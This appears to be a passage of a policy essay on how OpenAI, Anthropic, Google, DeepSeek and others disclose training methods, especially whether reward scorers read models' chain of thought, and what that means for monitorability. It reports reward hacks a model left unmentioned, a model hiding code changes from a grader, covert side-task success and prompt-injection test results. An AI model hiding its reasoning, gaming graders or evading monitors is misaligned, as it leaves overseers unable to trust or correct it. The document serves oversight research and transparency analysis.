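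Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk included a brief appendix on how early alignment tests had influenced training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, has about six pages on how the company evaluated the environments (the practice tasks with their tools and scoring), how it monitored the training data, how it tried to defeat its own monitoring of reinforcement learning, and the risk of contamination or Goodharting. That is several times the length of "Training data and process", the section on training in the Mythos Preview card, which Anthropic published the same day.

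### Google's short cards

Google planned from the start to spread its information over several documents. It told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", and it published the overdue card two weeks later. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) described model cards as a place for "essential information". Google would also publish one detailed technical report for each model family, and the report for the 2.5 series would follow once the series was generally available. Further reports would cover tests of dangerous capabilities.

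In the May edition of its card, Google described post-training only by listing types of data, namely instruction-tuning data (requests paired with good responses), human preference data and tool-use data. This reaches level 2 for ordinary post-training. The list doesn't explain how Google trained the model to think, although Google advertised that ability.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in the summer and has a useful section on architecture, training and data, but people who had been using the model since March had to decide how far to trust it without that section. Relying on a separate report also works badly for models released later in a family. On 1 August 2025, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for a version that reasons at greater length, and referred readers who wanted more detail to the existing report on the generally available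 2.5 models.

By November, Google had expanded the card itself. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that it was including more essential information than before, and the card did include more about the data. It lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed material, data from users of Google's products, data from Google's own workforce and synthetic data. Google also confirmed that the model was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one.

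In the card's only sentence on reinforcement learning, Google says it trained the model with techniques that "can leverage multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". That is a good level 2 disclosure, and it names the subject matter, which OpenAI's reused paragraph does not. The mention of theorem-proving hints at automatic scoring, since a computer can check a formal proof. But the card states only what the techniques "can leverage", not what Google did with them, and it does not explain what earned a reward.

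Google disclosed that it had changed Gemini 3 Pro's architecture but didn't describe the change. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and Google credited "developments to the model architecture" with part of the improvement over earlier families. For the new developments, this is level 1 disclosure without level 2. The phrase could refer to a more efficient way of choosing which weights to use or to a step towards latent reasoning, and the argument over Astra showed how differently experts regard those two changes.

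Google's description of its safety training is less detailed than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The card lists "conditional pre-training" and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures without explaining either. Conditional pre-training usually means tagging text during pretraining, for example by how toxic it is, so that developers can later steer the model with the tags. The critic is presumably another model that scores answers, but the card doesn't say what criteria the critic used or whether it saw the model's reasoning.

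When researchers at Stanford asked Google about the human-written data it had used, Google replied that it withholds such information "for safety and security reasons", according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. That reason is more persuasive for withholding the sources of sensitive data than for leaving out a sentence about what a critic rewarded.

### Google's longer reports

Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its risk tests in safety reports and summarises them in the cards. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which accompanies the Gemini 3 Pro card, describes how the company models threats and tests for them, but one passage shows why a description of training would be useful.

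Google ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on "a similar earlier version" of the model, and outside testers also worked with an earlier version. Google then trained the final version, found no material change in its general capabilities and ran a limited number of extra tests. Its conclusion that the earlier results still applied therefore rests on a capability comparison. The card does not describe what kind of training separated the two versions, so readers cannot judge how likely the comparison was to miss something.

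Companies commonly test versions of a model from before training ends, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the differences between these and the final version can matter. Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from different points in its training. Some did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or working autonomously. Anthropic took the cautious approach of giving its decision-makers the highest score from any snapshot. It did not repeat its trials with human participants on the final version, and relied on automated tests to show that this version resembled the earlier ones.

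Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon combines risk testing, safeguards and an alignment assessment in more than 90 pages. Its "Model Training" section, on page 8, comes under safety and security mitigations, so Google presents training there as one of its protections, alongside safeguards that operate when people use the model.

A more revealing passage appears more than 80 pages after the section on training. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) drew attention to Google's analysis there of a small training run, unconnected with any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. During the run, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is solid evidence about a method that developers might be tempted to use.

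Some of what Google knows about its training appears outside both kinds of document. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a post on a forum for alignment research, examines the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model imitates chosen answers. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual SFT mixture. On tests of safety and alignment, the resulting models were remarkably similar to the finished products, which had also been through the later stages of training.

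For these models, fine-tuning seems to produce most of the safety behaviour that the tests measure, and the later stages leave it largely intact. The finding doesn't rule out effects that the tests don't cover. It is still one of the most useful facts available about Gemini's training, because it identifies the stage where a change of method would most deserve attention. The cards include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same list of mitigations, without indicating which did more.

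Tracking the cards over time is laborious. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists 28 cards for Gemini models, 16 of them dated 2026. Each entry has at most one date, which may be when the card was first published or when it was last updated. The index dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, so it doesn't show the April version or the delay that critics complained about.

There is still a good case for Google's division, because a developer who wants to build an app needs to know a model's limits and permitted uses, which are easier to find in eight pages than in three hundred. The division would serve everyone if the card listed each training change that affects how to interpret the test results, with a reference to the page that has the details.

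### More pages, mostly about tests

The Claude 3.7 card was a little over 40 pages long. The card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's cards have grown more than sevenfold in less than two years, but almost none of the added length is in the passages about training. Mowshowitz found the new card so similar to the cards for the preceding models that he skipped the parts that had changed little.

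The table shows how some of the passages rate on the yardstick's four levels, alongside the best detail on training from elsewhere in the same document.

| Document | Training passage | Best detail elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | Reinforcement learning taught extended thinking: levels 1 and 2 | The rule for preferring one answer to a risky request over another: close to level 3 |
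| Claude Sonnet 5.5 summary | "Substantial post-training": below level 2 | An automatic grader from which Claude hid code changes: part of level 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro card | Reinforcement learning, with the types of data: level 2 | Named but unexplained safety methods: level 2 |

The extra pages are valuable, but test results are often hard to interpret without knowing the method. For example, Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The test used an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that had been trained against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, the attacker succeeded in 58% of its attempts against Haiku 4.5 and less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5.

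Haiku 5.5 may have become much harder to trick in general, or it may have been trained against this attacker or a similar one. Anthropic's summary doesn't specify which, whereas OpenAI's Astra card separated familiar attackers from new ones in its jailbreak tests. On a separate benchmark, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% to 7.1%, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. But Gray Swan also helped create that benchmark, so it would be reassuring to know what the model had seen in training.

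The companies could answer that tests measure behaviour directly, while readers of a training description have to guess at the training's effects. The Gemini fine-tuning study gives this argument some support, because the result surprised the researchers even though they had access to the training mixture and the unfinished models. If researchers with that access can't predict what a stage of training does, people who have read only a paragraph about it in a system card won't be able to either.

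But the same study also shows why it is useful to know how a model was trained. The researchers knew what the training stages were, so they could run an experiment to find out which one mattered. Tests cover only what somebody has already thought to measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling its own chain of thought, better than any current model. The benchmark that measures this ability did not exist when Google released the model in February 2026, so the tests in the card could not have revealed it. An account of how Google trained the model's reasoning would have been just as useful after the benchmark appeared, when researchers wanted to know where the ability had come from.

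## Disclosing whether a model's written reasoning was itself trained on

The training detail safety researchers request most is whether a scorer had access to the model's chain of thought and, if so, what it rewarded there. Researchers have found in experiments that scoring a model's reasoning can make the text a less faithful record of how the model reaches its answers. This detail therefore matters for every test and monitor that relies on the chain of thought, and outsiders can't work it out from the text.

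The question has become more pressing as models have become harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports that, in the models AISI had tested since its May forecast, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

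Knowing what the scorers could read would help explain this decline, and the cause affects what companies should do next. If scoring the reasoning caused part of the decline, developers could stop scoring it and might regain some of their ability to monitor models. There is no such simple remedy if models are becoming harder to monitor because they are more capable. OpenAI concluded from its research in November that this will happen to its models as they become more intelligent.

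### What researchers have asked developers to report

The best-known proposals are in a position paper that Korbak and colleagues published in July 2025. They signed it as individuals, so it does not commit their employers. They asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability and publish the results in system cards, along with the methods and their limitations. Developers would then consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

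They suggested several things to measure:

- whether another model finds the chain of thought clear and coherent;
- how much the model can do without writing anything down;
- whether altering the chain of thought changes the answer;
- how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in a simulated environment.

A developer could follow all of these recommendations without disclosing whether a scorer read the chain of thought, although the paper lists direct scoring among the main threats to monitorability. The omission makes some sense, because a good test would detect a loss of monitorability whatever its cause. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that nobody yet understood how much pressure a chain of thought can take before it becomes misleading. Researchers could find out sooner if developers published their test results together with what they had done to the reasoning during training.

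The paper stops short of asking companies never to score reasoning, because a firm promise to leave it alone might rule out methods that would make models safer. It also makes no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, because companies that show it might feel pressure to train it to look safe. Both points favour disclosure over a ban, since a company that has to report what it did can still experiment.

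*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) supports their caution. It describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward is based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It needs no monitor, so the model isn't trained to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had been artificially degraded. These were research models, and the result may not carry over to frontier ones. Still, it means that a company's statement that it scored the chain of thought could be good or bad news for monitorability, so readers need to know what the scorer rewarded.

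Later proposals focus on measurement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability and making it a key metric in development and deployment decisions. AISI had also called for measurement in its May report. The report's first author, Taylor, wrote in a personal capacity that oversight at that time seemed "pretty decent", so there was still something to preserve. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues more broadly that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

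A standard disclosure about scoring could be much shorter than a set of test results. It would need to cover which scorers could read the chain of thought, in what share of training, and what they rewarded. It should also cover whether the model learned from the reasoning of earlier models whose chain of thought had been scored. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published much of this information, mostly because something had gone wrong.

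### Anthropic's policy and its errors

In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it does not train against its models' chains of thought or against monitoring of their internal activity, with two exceptions. It made one deliberately, when it used filters with access to the reasoning to select some of the fine-tuning data from transcripts of earlier models.

The other exception was a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a practice task). The error was confined to office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of problems in science, engineering and mathematics. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning,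 but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

This is one of the most informative statements any company has made about its training. It gives the share of training and the kinds of task, and comes close to level 3. It doesn't explain how Anthropic found the error or how long it had lasted. Anthropic says there that it removed some content to protect intellectual property, so readers can't tell whether it cut those details from the public version or never wrote them down.

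It was not the first such incident, and *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes two others. Anthropic had reported in the Opus 4.6 system card that a different error exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes, concentrated near the end of training. According to the post, these made up less than 0.01% of samples. Someone reading that card at its release would reasonably have concluded that the exposure was tiny, and would have learned of the much larger error only from a later model's assessment.

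The other incident involved Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. According to the post, it happened because Anthropic's priorities were unclear about whether to avoid training against the reasoning at all. The post credits Anthropic and METR with clearing the matter up, and cites Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which METR reviewed. Outside reviewers can apparently help establish such facts as well as assess their importance.

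One reader of the post doubted that the 8% error had any effect. The reader argued that a task such as filling in a form on a computer is scored on whether the model completed it, so the reasoning should make no difference. Another reader replied that a model acting as scorer would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat, even if its job was only to check the result. Anthropic's account at least partly supports this reply, because the reward code that received the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which score by judgment rather than by a fixed rule.

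Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview had mixed results. The model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so its wording did not seem to carry a hidden meaning. On a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without being noticed, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change. Neither result isolates the effect of the error, because that would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one whose scorers never saw the reasoning.

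Such an error weakens Anthropic's safety argument fairly little, because the company wrote that it had little confidence in any frontier model to give a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning, and it relied on other evidence too. The Alignment Forum post acknowledges this, and says the incidents are not representative of how carefully Anthropic carries out the more central parts of its safety plan. Anthropic, however, listed errors in training among several problems that would be unacceptable in more capable models.

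Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos Preview, early in its training, imitated transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and that some of the earliest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A company could therefore truthfully say that no scorer had read a new model's chain of thought, even if the model had learned habits from one whose reasoning had been scored.

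### What OpenAI found in its earlier training

OpenAI made a similar disclosure later in 2026. It had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, and used it to scan earlier training runs. It found that graders, the language models that score another model's attempts, had been able to read the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* puts the affected share at 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

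OpenAI investigated whether the exposure had caused harm. It compared graders' scores with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference. Its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the properties it was studying did not change substantially.

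The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and estimated that its evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was that the graders might have had an effect too small to measure but large enough to matter over a very long training run. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to leave out something worrying, such as a misaligned goal.

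A rough calculation from the review shows why a small effect could still matter. OpenAI's comparison of graders was not precise enough to rule out the possibility that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, the amount of training affected could be as much as

10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

That is plausibly more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training makes reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI knows the true amount but did not publish it, because the scale of its reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive. The number would normally interest mainly competitors, but here it was the most important missing fact for judging a safety claim, so companies can't always separate commercially sensitive information from safety information.

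Redwood Research also warned outsiders against focusing too much on accidental scoring. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, and training pressure on a model's answers can spread to its reasoning. Either could easily have a larger effect than the small share of training in which a grader read the reasoning by mistake. This is a good reason to ask for a fuller statement, but asking about scorers is still useful because a company can answer that question from its own code.

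For its newest models, OpenAI has published more about the state of the reasoning than about what the scorers could read. The GPT-5.6 card has about seven pages on tests of the chain of thought, and the GPT-6 Astra card calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a statement from Tomek Korbak, who joined OpenAI after writing the position paper, attributing Astra's decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and not to direct pressure on its reasoning. The card denies only "significant" direct pressure, so it doesn't rule out an exposure like GPT-5.4 Thinking's. OpenAI now has a system for detecting such exposures, so it could report the percentage for each new model, even when it is zero.

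### What is known about Google

Several Google DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, helped write the position paper. Google's small training run, described in its Gemini 4 Argon report, also gave direct evidence of the danger.

But neither that run nor the Gemini 3 Pro card shows what the scorers of a released Gemini model had access to. This matters for Google as much as for the other companies, because its framework also lists chain-of-thought monitoring as a possible safeguard.

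### Whether the companies had to disclose this

None of the three frameworks explicitly requires a company to report whether a scorer read the chain of thought. OpenAI's disclosure looks voluntary. Its framework covers facts that were decisive in releasing a model, and an error nobody had noticed at the time can't have been decisive. The framework also has no clause requiring OpenAI to correct an earlier account of a model's development.

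Anthropic's case is less clear. The company said its April assessment was part of carrying out version 3 of its policy, which requires it to cover factors material to its risk analysis. An error that may have affected a model's ability to keep secrets is probably material, but Anthropic decides what counts. The company went slightly further than the policy by saying it had redacted proprietary information only where no comparable public benefit justified publishing it, which is close to the test in the Seoul commitments. The disclosure about Opus 4.6 appeared in a system card, which the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish with every model.

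Voluntary disclosure puts the more careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI could report its error only because it had built a system to look for such errors, and both companies drew criticism that a developer with no such system would have avoided. The reviewers seem aware of this, since both Redwood Research and the Alignment Forum post thank the companies for their openness. A rule that required companies to report only the errors they know about would make the problem worse by giving them a reason not to look, so the rule would also have to require them to look for errors.

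### Whether an outsider could check

The Alignment Forum post inadvertently shows how little outsiders can tell. It praises OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in protecting its models' reasoning from this kind of training. This was a reasonable inference, because OpenAI's models often openly described their intention to misbehave, and the writers had been told that OpenAI staff were working hard on the problem. OpenAI disclosed only later that some reasoning had been exposed to such training. The exposure was small, so the praise may still have been largely deserved, but nobody outside the company could have known about it.

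With access to the training system, the check is fairly easy. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* suggests taking 100 random examples of exactly what the scorer received and looking for any reasoning in them. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance of missing the problem is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 4,000, provided the person checking knows what to look for. The same sample would be nearly useless against the smaller error in Opus 4.6. With 0.01% of episodes affected, it would find an example only about 1% of the time.

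An automated test can cover many more episodes. A developer replaces the chain of thought in a finished attempt, keeps everything else the same, and scores the attempt again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the scorer is responding to the reasoning. The post estimates that noticing Anthropic's larger error should have taken someone a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would take a couple of weeks to set up. These are guesses from outside the company, but they suggest that the time required isn't the main obstacle.

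Outside reviewers' limited access makes it hard for them to verify what a company discloses. Redwood Research could question OpenAI about its draft, and OpenAI added answers to all the most important questions, but Redwood still had to trust what the company reported. OpenAI staff said that one scenario that worried Redwood was unlikely, but could not share the reason. Redwood thought the evidence looked very reasonable if readers gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but would not convince anyone who suspected the company of selecting favorable evidence. METR's checklist for GPT-5 had a similar weakness because OpenAI supplied the answers.

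monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a way round this. Independent evaluators would work inside the developer and test specific safety claims, for example that monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent operating without permission. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The claims in this proposal concern models in internal use, but "no scorer could read the chain of thought" would suit the same approach. An evaluator with access to the scorers' inputs could test that claim and publish the percentage affected without revealing any of the tasks, the rewards or the amount of computing power.

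## Fuller descriptions of training, and outside scores for transparency

The Chinese company DeepSeek has disclosed which of its scorers could read a model's chain of thought, along with much else that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave out. The model is R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 with downloadable weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The current, longer version of the paper comes closer to level 4 of the yardstick than any system card from the other three companies.

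The extra length is partly due to peer review. Nature published a version of the paper in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reviewers' comments led the team to clarify what kinds of data it had used and how safe the model was, and to describe the model in less human terms.

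### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. Computer programs scored all the answers, giving equal weight to a correct result and the required format. DeepSeek didn't use another neural network for scoring because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers during long training.

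R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought grew longer, and after about 8,000 updates it began to write "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the same pretrained model and built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, first-person style. These came from R1-Zero's correct solutions, which human annotators and other models had rewritten.
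2. It used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
3. It fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples. Roughly 600,000 were correct solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. It ran 1,700 more updates of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, it added general requests, which two other models scored for helpfulness or harmlessness.

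DeepSeek stopped at 400 because more training against these scorers could lead to reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

The two scorers in the last stage had access to different text. The helpfulness scorer saw only the final answer, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness scorer read the whole response, including the chain of thought. The language reward also depended directly on the chain of thought:

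language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

R1's rewards for correct answers ignored the reasoning text, but its harmlessness and language rewards did not, so Raschka's description of the training as ignoring that text is only partly right. A lack of harmful plans in R1's chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. DeepSeek also warned that R1's first-person style might lead users to trust it more than they should, since the style largely reflects the company's design choices.

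These are level 3 facts, and a system card could include them in two or three sentences.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sets how strongly to reinforce an attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same question. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict the reward. The second model takes a lot of memory and computing power, and predicting the reward is difficult when the model being trained may revise its reasoning halfway through.

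Suppose the model makes G attempts at a question, with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the G rewards

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The advantages are

(1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 for each correct attempt

(0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 for each wrong one

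so in order they are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and last attempts more likely and the middle two less likely. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73, because GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four had received the same score, the differences from the mean would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the rewards on that question.

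The model's weights then change so as to increase

average over i of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD ]

Here ρᵢ is the current model's probability of writing attempt i, divided by the probability for the version that wrote it. "Clip" keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much a single lucky attempt can change the model. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so there is no further reward for making a successful attempt more likely once the model is 11 times as likely to write it. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β, the weight of the penalty for that drift, was 0.001. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates.

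DeepSeek also published the scale of the training. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update, for 10,400 updates. The company put the cost of R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. This excludes pretraining the base model, so the full cost of R1 was far higher. OpenAI left this kind of number off the axes of its o1 charts.

### What the R1 paper leaves out

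A strict reader would place the paper just short of level 4, because outsiders have the settings but not all the tasks. Guo and colleagues released the models but only samples of the training data. An outsider could therefore repeat the method on other problems but could not rebuild R1.

DeepSeek describes the pretraining data even more vaguely, as ordinary web pages and e-books. It says it did not deliberately include text written by other models, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of this text there was.

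DeepSeek reports enough numbers for a reader to check some of them against each other. It trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, which matches the 101,000 chip-hours it reports. The question counts are harder to reconcile. At 32 questions per update, 10,400 updates would use about 333,000 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the reasoning problems listed in the paper add up to fewer than 90,000. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than the one it lists. The o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cards give no numbers that would let a reader notice such a discrepancy.

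### Testing R1's safety

Because the weights are public, outsiders can test R1 without DeepSeek's permission. Stanford's HELM project tested it on several public safety benchmarks, and its scores were close to those of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 responded safely to 97.5% of a set of plainly harmful requests, compared with 99% for o1. DeepSeek included these results in its safety report as they stood in April 2025, so it completed at least that part of the report about three months after releasing the model.

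DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine its models for Nature. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* called this rare for an AI company. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that unless companies share much of this process, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

DeepSeek's own tests were less favorable to R1 than HELM's. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them, compared with 9.0% for o1 and 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the other companies' results include any filters they apply. With DeepSeek's filter, R1's rate fell to 8.5%. The filter looks for keywords in the user's message and sends suspicious conversations to another model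 for review. It runs only on DeepSeek's own service, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without it. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate and recommended that developers add a similar filter.

R1's reasoning was also less safe than its answers. On HarmBench, another public benchmark, the unfiltered model passed 58% of the tests when DeepSeek showed the judge only the answers, and 35% when the judge also saw the chain of thought. Many of the failures were requests for copyrighted song lyrics, so the scores overstate the danger. But the gap suggests that a good deal of objectionable text stayed in the reasoning even though a scorer had penalised such text in training.

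The safety report covers harmful answers in several languages and attempts to get around the model's refusals. It doesn't cover whether the model deceives its developers, which OpenAI had tested for o1-preview. The two companies' disclosures are almost mirror images:

| | DeepSeek's R1 paper | OpenAI's o1 card |
|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | Types and numbers | Not disclosed |
| What earned a reward | Disclosed for each stage | Not disclosed |
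| What the scorers could read | Disclosed for the main scorers | Not disclosed |
| Computing power | 147,000 chip-hours, excluding pretraining | Not disclosed |
| Tests for harmful answers | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for deception | No | Yes |

A company can therefore describe its training method fully and still do little safety testing. Publishing the method doesn't prevent more testing, but companies that publish their weights may have less use for the results, because they can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

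### Kimi K3 and the spread of methods

Chinese developers still publish technical reports, though not all are as detailed about rewards as R1's. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. The company promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by 27 July and to give further details of the training in a technical report. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the company did both.

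According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, the report is 47 pages long. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine teacher models, one for each combination of three areas (general tasks, work as an agent and programming) and three levels of reasoning effort. It then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own attempts and learns from how likely the relevant teacher would have been to write the same thing. *Kimi K3*, by arxiviq, describes the reward for this last stage, so that part of the disclosure is close to level 3.

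On-policy distillation normally applies to every token the student writes, including its chain of thought, so a reader who wants to rely on K3's reasoning would need to know what the scorers saw for all nine teachers.

Pretraining data remains the weakest part of these descriptions. NVIDIA, which offers K3 on its own platform, notes that Moonshot's model card does not disclose the datasets or how the company collected and labelled them. For V4, released earlier in 2026, DeepSeek discloses that it trained separate expert models with fine-tuning and GRPO and then merged them by distillation, but NVIDIA lists the collection of V4's training data as undisclosed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public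 consortium that released everything for its national model, including the data and the training code, so full level 4 disclosure is possible for a developer with no product to protect.

Published methods help competitors. According to genaiassembling, K3 compresses attention using a method from DeepSeek's V2 and builds on V3's routing method, which Moonshot made more precise. K3 also optimised the code for one of DeepSeek's core operations, cutting its running time by 55.1%. People who worry that AI is advancing too fast have reason to dislike this kind of exchange, and it supports the companies' argument that secrecy slows the field.

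However, the weights spread abilities more directly than the description does. According to arxiviq, K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, but failed to produce a working attack in 75% of a set of harder tasks. A criminal who wants to use that ability needs the weights and some hardware, and has no use for a description of the nine teachers. The description mostly helps organisations with enough computing power to train their own model. A company that keeps its weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, could publish much more about its training without giving criminals anything as useful as the weights.

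Moonshot at least reported those hacking results, whereas the SemiAnalysis survey found no published safety results for most Chinese models.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known outside measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on.) Developers earn points on 100 indicators, which range from how a company builds its model to how people use it, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The training method falls under how the model is built, as do data and computing power.

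*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies, each on one leading model. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, using an AI agent to look for documents they had missed. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but the team had finalised the scores by then and another author reviewed his work.

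Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in any year. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Anthropic came second, OpenAI fifth and Meta last. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta had not published a technical report for Llama 4.

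OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney scored zero on the group of indicators covering basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Companies also did poorly on training data, as they had in both earlier editions. On the indicators about building a model, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest. Business customers may insist on knowing more about what they buy, or these companies may have fewer valuable secrets.

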